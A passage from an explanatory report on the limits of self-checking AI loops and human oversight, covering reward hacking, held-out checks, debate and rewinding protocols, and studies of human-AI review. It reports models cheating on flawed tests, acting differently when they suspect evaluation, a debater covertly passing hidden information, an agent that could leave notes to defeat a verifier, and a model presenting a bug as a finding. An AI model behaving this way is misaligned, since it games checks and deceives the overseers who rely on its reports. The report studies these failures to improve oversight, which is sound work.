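Other results suggest that these problems can be reduced. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Plain instructions removed most of the cheating in Kouremetis's tests, and a relevance term removed most of the padding in the first factuality study. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

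The studies give good reason to believe that models exploit flawed graders, but none of them measures how likely such a model is to try to take control, or to succeed. Christiano's percentages therefore remain a personal judgement about something nobody has tested.

### Checks kept out of training

A developer can detect gaming with a held-out check, one that never affects the model's weights. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the model has probably learned to satisfy the reward instead of doing the task. In the first factuality study, GPT-4o's comparisons served as the held-out check. The reward for precision and detail scored best on the training measure, and only its 36.9% win rate in those comparisons revealed the problem.

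A held-out check is more informative when it works differently from the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to measure precision in training and in the final test, but both measurements followed the VeriScore method and searched Google, so an answer that exploits a weakness in the method could pass both. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded answers that the evidence did not contradict, so a false claim could pass if no retrieved page mentioned it. Their final test of long answers was stricter and counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. Error rates fell on this test too, so the model had not simply switched to claims that the evidence could not refute.

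A held-out check becomes less independent with repeated use. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of the ten other tests. This is a sensible protection, but those tests then helped to choose the final model, so their scores are no longer fully independent evidence. The model trained on the graded reward still lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule either did not apply to that run or took effect too late.

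Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot memorise the answers from training data, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Christiano said in Toronto that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). People reading the model's reasoning might notice this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

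### Combined rewards and human readers

Adding a quality term to the reward works because it covers something that the fact check misses, and the fact check catches errors that a quality rating can miss. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded only an AI judge's rating of overall quality, the share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B won 68% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart, even though its precision was 13 points lower. A model trained on either reward alone can therefore raise its score at the expense of what the other measures. Using several different checkers leaves fewer outputs that can wrongly pass all of them, but it can't protect a quality that none of them measures.

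People can find such gaps by reading outputs, and it's best to start with the highest-scoring ones because training moves the model towards them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation and gave cost as the reason, citing an estimate of $4 per response. At that price, reading 100 top-scoring answers would cost $400. If 3% of top-scoring answers were gamed, and readers could recognise the gaming, they would find at least one case in a sample of that size 95% of the time. Difficult material would cost more to read, but a sample this small could have exposed the padding without a second AI judge.

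When a reader finds a bad output, someone has to repair the checker or change the reward. If the developer only lowers that output's score, the flaw in the checker remains and the model can learn to exploit it again. In Vaid's teams, a note telling agents that the test was broken cut copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44% of cases, but copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell only from 95% to 81%. Removing the accepted cheat from the shared record would probably work better, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated.

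## Claims that no tool can settle

A tool-checking loop can verify only the claims its tool can test. The rest of the output reaches the reader unchecked, written just as confidently and perhaps in a text labelled as verified by the system. If the conclusion the reader will act on is unchecked, correct checks of names and dates give little protection. Better tools may even increase the danger, because a reader who sees more claims marked as verified is less likely to question the others.

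### What falls outside the check

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to buy software that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The system writes a ten-page report in favour. A checker confirms the price, the published accuracy figures and the date of regulatory approval, but the report could still mislead the hospital in other ways.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
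| Forecast | The vendor will cut its price next year | Waiting a year |
| Claim that needs a new experiment | The software will work equally well on this hospital's older scanners | A trial on those scanners |
| Omission | The report leaves out a cheaper product | A complete list of what it should cover |
| Relevance and importance | It spends two pages on accuracy in adults, but most of the patients are children | Knowing which facts matter to this decision |
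| Value judgement | One more bleed found is worth twenty more false alarms | A decision, not a measurement |
| What the user wanted | The report compares products, but the hospital wanted to relieve its night staff | Asking the hospital |
| The model's own reasons | "I chose this product for its accuracy" | Evidence of what produced the recommendation |

Some of these claims could be checked in principle, but checking them takes too much time or money. In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. Someone had to make and test all 322 in a laboratory to find those 35. Computer experiments can be expensive too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The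 agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and measuring this took thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Omissions are also hard to check, because a tool that splits a text into claims has nothing to look up when a claim is missing. A checklist helps if someone knows in advance what the report should contain, but a hospital that already knew every product on the market would have less need for the report.

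A model's explanation of its answer may sound plausible and still be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer. A developer can test for a suspected bias. For instance, if a model recommends a product from a list, the developer can reorder the list and see whether the recommendation changes. That test can reveal one hidden influence but can't rule out others.

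The question of whether a formal theorem statement means what mathematicians had in mind is another case of working out what the user wanted.

### How much error the unchecked part adds

Let c be the coverage, meaning here the share of claims that the loop checks. If e₁ is the error rate that remains among checked claims and e₂ the error rate among unchecked ones, the error rate for the whole output is

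c × e₁ + (1 − c) × e₂

With c = 0.8, e₁ = 1% and e₂ = 10%, the total error rate is 2.8%. A report with 100 claims would contain 2.8 errors on average, 2 of them among the 20 claims that nobody checked.

| Situation | Total error |
|---|---|
| 80% coverage, errors of 1% and 10% | 2.8% |
| The same, with a perfect checker | 2.0% |
| The same errors, with 90% coverage | 1.9% |
| A perfect checker, but unchecked errors rise to 14% | 2.8% |

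Extending the checker's coverage by ten percentage points helps slightly more here than making the checker perfect. The last row shows how a company could lose the whole benefit of a perfect checker, which might happen if its writers and reviewers paid less attention to the unchecked claims because the rest had passed.

These figures also count every error equally. If the unchecked claims include the recommendation, an error in one of them could plausibly do five times as much harm as an error in a checked claim. Errors in the unchecked fifth of the report would then account for 93% of the expected harm in the first row.

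Nobody can calculate e₂ from the loop's records because the loop never tested those claims, so someone has to judge a sample by other means. People may not agree on what counts as an error in a value judgement, and omissions don't appear among the claims at all. The formula therefore supports the objection, but it covers only statements with a right answer.

### Disagreement about facts

The formula depends on a clear line between claims that a tool can settle and claims that it can't, but in news reporting that line is blurred. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers to political questions. They could consult outside sources and were told to call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it.

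The specialists agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. A search can find speeches by diplomats, but someone has to decide how many countries the speeches must cover and whether a call for reform counts as saying there is such a deficit.

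An AI judge with web access scored a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the final labels, which senior experts settled where the specialists disagreed. Macro-F1 averages performance on true and false claims so that the more common kind doesn't dominate, and a perfect score is 1. The judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous, so some of its apparent mistakes were problems with the labels. In one case, the judge rejected an AI answer's claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

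Judging claims about a single document can also be hard. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on reviewers' claims about scientific papers. The models had to label each claim as supported by the paper, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. OpenAI's o4-mini labelled 87% of claims correctly when they came from the paper itself. But on 300 reviewers' claims that people had labelled by hand, no model that read the whole paper got more than 38% right. Always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%.

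The models were small or old, and they also lacked some of the evidence. They saw only the paper, while the hand labels largely match labels drawn from the discussion between authors and reviewers. Whether a claim could be checked depended heavily on which documents the checker had. Two AI labellers, with a person settling their disagreements, marked 45% of the 800 claims as impossible to determine from the paper alone, and 11% of the same claims when they used the discussion.

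The two labellers needed a person to break a tie slightly more often on factual claims (41%) than on subjective ones (38%), so separating facts from opinions beforehand would not have isolated the difficult claims.

### Whole pieces of work, graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design. People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would still have rejected or returned every piece of work.

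One of the mistakes would have been very hard for a tool to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the logs would have confirmed the 22% figure, because the error was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

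Models' bias towards their own work undermines attempts to extend a self-checking loop by having a model grade whatever the tools can't test. More capable models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation whose standards partly reflect house style, so another employer might accept more of the work. The October results also only partly support the objection. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement, but they still met many of the requirements that no tool could have tested.

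### Splitting a judgement into small checks

One reply from defenders of tool-checking loops is that a question too large to check may break into parts that a person or a tool can check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out when this is reliable. In their protocol, a person questions an AI system about one fixed claim and rejects it as soon as any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

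Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements, such as two talks by one speaker not overlapping, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. This can be a weak test. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, five random checks miss the conflict 90% of the time. It would take 228 random checks to reduce that chance below 1%, so the organiser would do better to check each of the 50 requirements once.

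Other claims can be tested with a few small checks because a false claim would fail many of them. To test whether a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, one can pick a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which avoids multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, however few of its entries are wrong, so five independent tests leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting it.

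People also make mistakes when they check claims, so extra human checks reject more true claims, just as extra AI checkers do. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time and any mistake leads to rejection, a true claim passes all twenty checks only 67% of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc recount an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their views on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

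Splitting would help the hospital with the forecast, since a tool can check the vendor's past prices but not next year's. It would do little for the value judgement, because dividing the trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms produces smaller value judgements, and the protocol excludes statements with no definite truth value.

### Writing the criteria down

Another reply is that people can write explicit criteria for a vague quality and let an AI judge apply them. *NewsBench* offers some of the best evidence for this. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals described how they assess political information, and the researchers turned these descriptions into guidelines. Revising the guidelines raised agreement among specialists from 0.74 to 0.82 on what type of source an answer had cited.

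The method also worked for political neutrality. The guidelines sort questions by type and set different rules for each. An answer to a loaded question, for example, should correct the false premise without overcorrecting. Specialists' agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.39 on whether a claim was true. The AI judge scored 0.85 on neutrality and 0.69 on truth. A quality that sounds subjective can be easier to judge consistently than a fact if people have agreed on rules for it.

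Consistent judgements can still follow a bad rule. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as neutral, and they don't present their definition as the only or best one. Written criteria leave less work for the person who inspects each output, but more for whoever decides what is acceptable.

A good score on one criterion may also not predict a good score on another. Of the four models in *NewsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources, but the AI judge rated only 59% of its answers free of false claims, compared with 91% for GPT-5.5, which cited weaker sources. The judge's errors make these percentages uncertain, but a loop that judged accuracy by source quality would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

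Averaging over many criteria creates a further problem, because a model can earn points on the easy ones. In Epoch's October test, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A piece of work that scores 65% may need only a few small repairs, or it may fail at the hardest step.

### Letting a few human judgements settle a large question

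Debate and interactive proof are more ambitious. They are designed to settle a question that would otherwise take thousands of human judgements by asking a person for only a few.

Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. Each states a total for each half of the pile. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which a person can read. Debate applies the same idea to arguments, with each side pointing to the step where the other goes wrong.

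Experiments give debate some support. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, human and AI judges were more accurate when two debaters argued for different answers than when one advocate argued alone, half the time for the wrong answer. When the lone advocate was a person, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

The theory of debate assumes that one debater argues for the truth. If both models misread an invoice in the same way, they won't dispute it, and the person judging never sees the error. Models from different companies make some of the same errors, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Even an honest debater can lose, because a dishonest one may build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw.

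*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that needs only one model and doesn't assume that it is truthful. Suppose a model reports that most of 10,000 customer complaints mention late delivery, when a person reading all of them would find it in only 40%. To back up its report, the model needs a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each complaint, in which more than half are "yes", so more than 10% of the answers must be wrong. If a person reads 44 complaints picked at random and compares them with the list, the chance of finding no wrong answers is below 1%.

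In a large computation the list would be too long to send, so the verifier asks for single entries. A dishonest model could then wait to see which entries the verifier requests, answer those truthfully and place its false answers elsewhere. The protocol prevents this by using the fact that the verifier controls the computer on which the model runs:

1. The model works out the full list of answers, and the verifier saves a copy of the model's state.
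2. The verifier asks for one entry and compares it with a human judgement or another trusted source.
3. The verifier restores the saved copy, so the model has no memory of that question, and asks for a different entry.
4. By sampling an encoded record of the computation in the same way, the verifier also tests whether the conclusion follows from the listed answers.

Guan and colleagues tried this on computations containing up to about 67 million judgements. The verifier needed to check a median of about 76 of them, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. A small program that recognises handwritten digits supplied the judgements instead of a person. The test computations must also have tolerated many wrong answers, because 76 random checks can give that much certainty only if about 30% of the answers behind any false result are wrong.

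The guarantee applies only to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. If 4,990 of the 10,000 complaints mentioned late delivery, 11 wrong judgements would be enough to support the false claim that most did, and a person would need to check thousands of complaints to be confident of finding even one of the errors. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question that needs oversight when they ask which laws a company has broken, based on hundreds of pages of records. The answer could depend on a single memo, which random checks would probably miss.

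The protocol also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about earlier questions. The verifier would have to block or reset every such channel, which is harder for an agent with many tools than for a model that only produces text.

These proofs treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. That works for a question such as whether a complaint mentions late delivery, but less well for the claims in *NewsBench*, because two specialists could answer the same query differently.

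An exchange between models may be harmful even if the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a form of debate in which one model estimates, step by step, how likely each intermediate answer is to be "yes". The other model can challenge an estimate, and the verifier then tests it by collecting samples. A limited number of samples can't expose very small deviations, so the first model can bias its estimates slightly without losing.

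In a paper from September 2026, Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can use this freedom to convey information about a second question that the debate was not meant to settle, while still winning and leaving the verdict correct. Each shaded estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proof concerns extra information, and it shows that a debater required to make accurate statements is still free to choose among them. It doesn't show that debate gives wrong answers. Holland and colleagues also cite separate work in which language models manipulated people's beliefs through their use of evidence, without stating anything directly false. In a debate about the head-scan software, a model could argue correctly that the product is accurate and pick true examples that also make a competitor look unsafe. The judge might later reject the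 competitor without having examined it.

Holland and colleagues propose a further check for estimates that lean the same way over several rounds. The check reduces this kind of influence but gives the verifier more work, and it doesn't prevent a debater from conveying information in other ways.

### Habits that carry over from checkable work

Some developers might hope that a model trained on mathematics and code, where tools can check the results, will be equally careful in work that no tool can check. Models are improving at both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now succeed about half the time on some checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

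Progress on both kinds of work doesn't show that progress on one causes progress on the other, and Epoch's November results suggest that the two are only weakly linked. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, most of which software can grade. On the hand-graded work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that their benchmark scores would not have predicted.

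Cheating can also carry over to new tasks. In Vaid's experiments with faulty tests, many agents that had seen a cheat accepted then cheated on the next problem in the same conversation. If a model learns in training that satisfying the checker is enough, it may treat a human reader as another checker to satisfy.

To find out whether good habits have carried over, someone has to grade work that the tools can't, as Epoch's staff did. This reply could therefore justify having people read only a sample of each new model's work, but not removing them altogether.

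### Tools that reach further each year

The set of claims that tools can settle changes over time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Laboratories run by robots can also let a self-checking AI test some claims that need an experiment.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea back two decades to the "Robot Scientist", a machine that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Newer systems let a language model plan the experiments, but a physical test still depends on how well the laboratory interprets its measurements. One automated laboratory, A-Lab, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny showed that its success rate depended on trusting how it had identified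 them.

Checking has also lagged behind what the systems can produce. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% described any method for checking that a result was new. Only one system used an outside test to validate results as part of its loop, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small and centred on computing research, and the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

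Better tools will help with some parts of the hospital's report more than others. A trial could show how well the software works on the older scanners, but not how many false alarms the hospital should accept. A forecast can't be checked until the date it refers to, and the hospital may have signed a contract by then.

Coverage also depends on what people ask models to do. When tools make one kind of work safe to hand over, people are likely to give models harder work, much of which those tools can't check. The share of a model's claims that anyone can check could therefore stay the same or fall even as the tools improve.

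## How well people check, alone and with tools

Work that the tools can't check falls to people, who also make mistakes. A company deciding whether a self-checking loop can replace its reviewers should compare the loop with those reviewers, not with ideal ones. The maintainers in METR's study, for example, accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

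### Specialists working alone

While building the *DeepFact* test set, Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists check research reports. They recruited PhD students who each had at least one first-author paper in the field they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, AI agents wrote a report on each, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then judged about 40 claims per report. The claims included 143 hidden test items with known answers, of which 120 were planted errors and 23 were true claims with a narrow scope. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

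Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the items were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were planted errors they accepted. They therefore missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, in their own fields and in reports they had chosen.

An earlier pilot suggests why. Checking a single difficult claim could take hours, and reviewers' attention declined over long sessions. Reviewers were slower and less accurate when a claim was even slightly outside their expertise. Adding a second reviewer helped less than one might expect, because second reviewers from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first.

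Other experts have done much better. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with AI models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions a checker accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. A perfect score is 1. On medical questions chosen because they were hard for AI, a single clinician scored 0.55 and the best model 0.94, while accepting every solution would have scored 0.44. On surgery questions, three clinicians voting together scored 0.94, the same as the best model. In Lojban, an invented language with a logical grammar, a single expert scored 0.92 and the best model 0.90, a difference too small to mean much. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

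### Specialists auditing an AI's evidence

In the second part of the *DeepFact* experiment, an AI agent checked the same claims. When its verdict differed from the specialist's, the specialist compared the agent's reasons and evidence with their own and decided whether to change the label. The specialists knew that both the agent's verdicts and their own contained errors, but not how accurate the agent was. Over three rounds, each with a stronger agent, the specialists' accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

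The table shows what happened to the known-answer items. Its shares add up to the scores before and after the first audit.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

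By these figures, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the items. The specialists' 80.4% beat both that and their own earlier score, so they were doing more than copying the agent. When only one of them was right, the specialists settled on the right answer about four times out of five, whether it was their own or the agent's. A wrong answer from the agent misled them on only 2.8% of items.

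In the largest group of remaining errors, 11.2% of items, both the specialist and the agent were wrong. The audit corrected none of them. It sends a claim back to the specialist only when the two disagree, so an error they share usually goes unexamined. A stronger agent in the next round could expose some of these errors by disagreeing with the specialist, which helps explain why accuracy kept rising.

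The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the 90.9%. The test set has 15 reports and each specialist took three, which implies only five specialists. Planted errors made up 84% of the known-answer items, but only 27% of the other claims were found to be unsupported, so people's accuracy on an ordinary report could be quite different. The researchers could also establish the answer to every known-answer item from published sources.

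### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Having specialists judge every claim first is expensive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a cheaper arrangement in which people see only the cases where the AI is unsure. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with web search judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

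The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Paid online raters without special training were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

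Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Only one of the nine versions significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but left out its verdict and reasoning. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and they did no worse than without help when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

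Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing arguments for both verdicts did not mislead people, but it didn't help them either, perhaps because it gave them twice as much to read.

With evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of the last two points may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The best form of help therefore depends on the reviewer's skill.

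Dividing the work this way also leaves most of the remaining errors in cases that no person reviews. The AI's accuracy figures imply that about 125 of its 1,638 confident verdicts were wrong, which is about three-quarters of all the errors left in the 91.3%-accurate system. Better human reviewers can't catch these errors unless they also see some of the confident cases.

### The same idea on harder tasks

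A year later, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a team that included the Google DeepMind study's first author, Rishub Jain, tried to extend that study's result to other kinds of oversight. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items by plurality vote, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

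The raters and the AI often failed on different items. The raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. The raters' errors also correlated less with the AI's (0.41) than a Gemini model's errors did (0.60), which makes a person a more useful second opinion than another model.

No method that Shi and colleagues tested captured much of this potential. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each, the combined system averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI. On these tasks, the AI's confidence was a weaker guide to its errors than in the fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues had also chosen their 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it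 is.

Help from the AI made the raters' errors more like its own. On items that a Sonnet model got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when the model offered them three possible answers, each with a short reason. A second method, in which a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second.

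This loss does not show in average accuracy, which the second method raised from 62.5% to 64.5%. People made fewer mistakes where the AI was right but more where it was wrong, and the second change matters more for an overseer. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the differences. They also did not test showing people search evidence without a verdict, which had worked best in the earlier study, so the two studies do not contradict each other on that point.

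### Research that confirms the AI's answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an AI's mistakes when they have time to investigate. The study gave 106 freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and an explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

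Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting them all without doing any research. A second group, which also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, scored 73%. Experts reviewed these questions for the cases GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

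After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But several participants said they took finding nothing to contradict the AI as a sign that it was right. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In an unfamiliar field, a reader may find nothing because they don't know what to look for.

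Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which non-experts talking to a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. This fits a strategy in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. They can raise their scores this way, but they don't detect any of the model's errors on the questions they copy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear on a second task about long stories.

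Expertise seems the most likely reason that the *DeepFact* specialists resisted wrong verdicts when these freelancers did not. Both groups gave an opinion before seeing the AI's, so that step alone isn't enough. The specialists knew the field, had already researched the claim and could compare two sets of evidence, whereas the freelancers had little basis for their first opinion. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

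### The wider record of people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences between these conditions in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

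| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The first two rows correspond to different senses of "replace". People judge better with AI help than alone. But if the aim is simply the fewest errors, it would have been better, on average across the experiments, to use only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger.

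Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add less as AI improves, unless reviewers improve too or receive better evidence.

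The results varied greatly between experiments, nearly all of which gave the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The first *DeepFact* audit is an exception to the general pattern, because the combination beat an agent that was better than the specialists.

Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. A reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests this may be because most experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave this feedback and with losses in studies that did not. This evidence is tentative, since the studies differed in other ways. If it holds up, reviewers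 should regularly learn the outcomes of cases they have judged.

### Fatigue and fading skill

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but a reviewer at work may approve an agent's actions all day for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such work weakens the abilities it requires. People who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Those who no longer do the underlying task also lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators are out of practice when the machine fails and they have to take over.

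According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI developers Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Google DeepMind has warned of attacks designed to cause it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 300 actions, three of them harmful. If a filter sends the reviewer 20 actions, including two of the harmful ones, a careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions stops 1.8 on average. If the filter sends all 300 and the tired reviewer catches only half of the harmful ones, the average falls to 1.5. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing people at work, and the best number of actions to send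 for review depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage can spread. If a developer trains a model on tired reviewers' approvals, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, a form of reward hacking that makes the next review worse.

Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, and it doesn't measure how fast oversight declines. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The raters in the Google DeepMind study got better with practice, but this doesn't clearly count against the claim. They were actively checking facts in sessions of one to three hours, which is closer to the practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend than to clicking "approve".

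Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Managers can also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. These measures are sensible, but they take up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

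### Auditor or inspector

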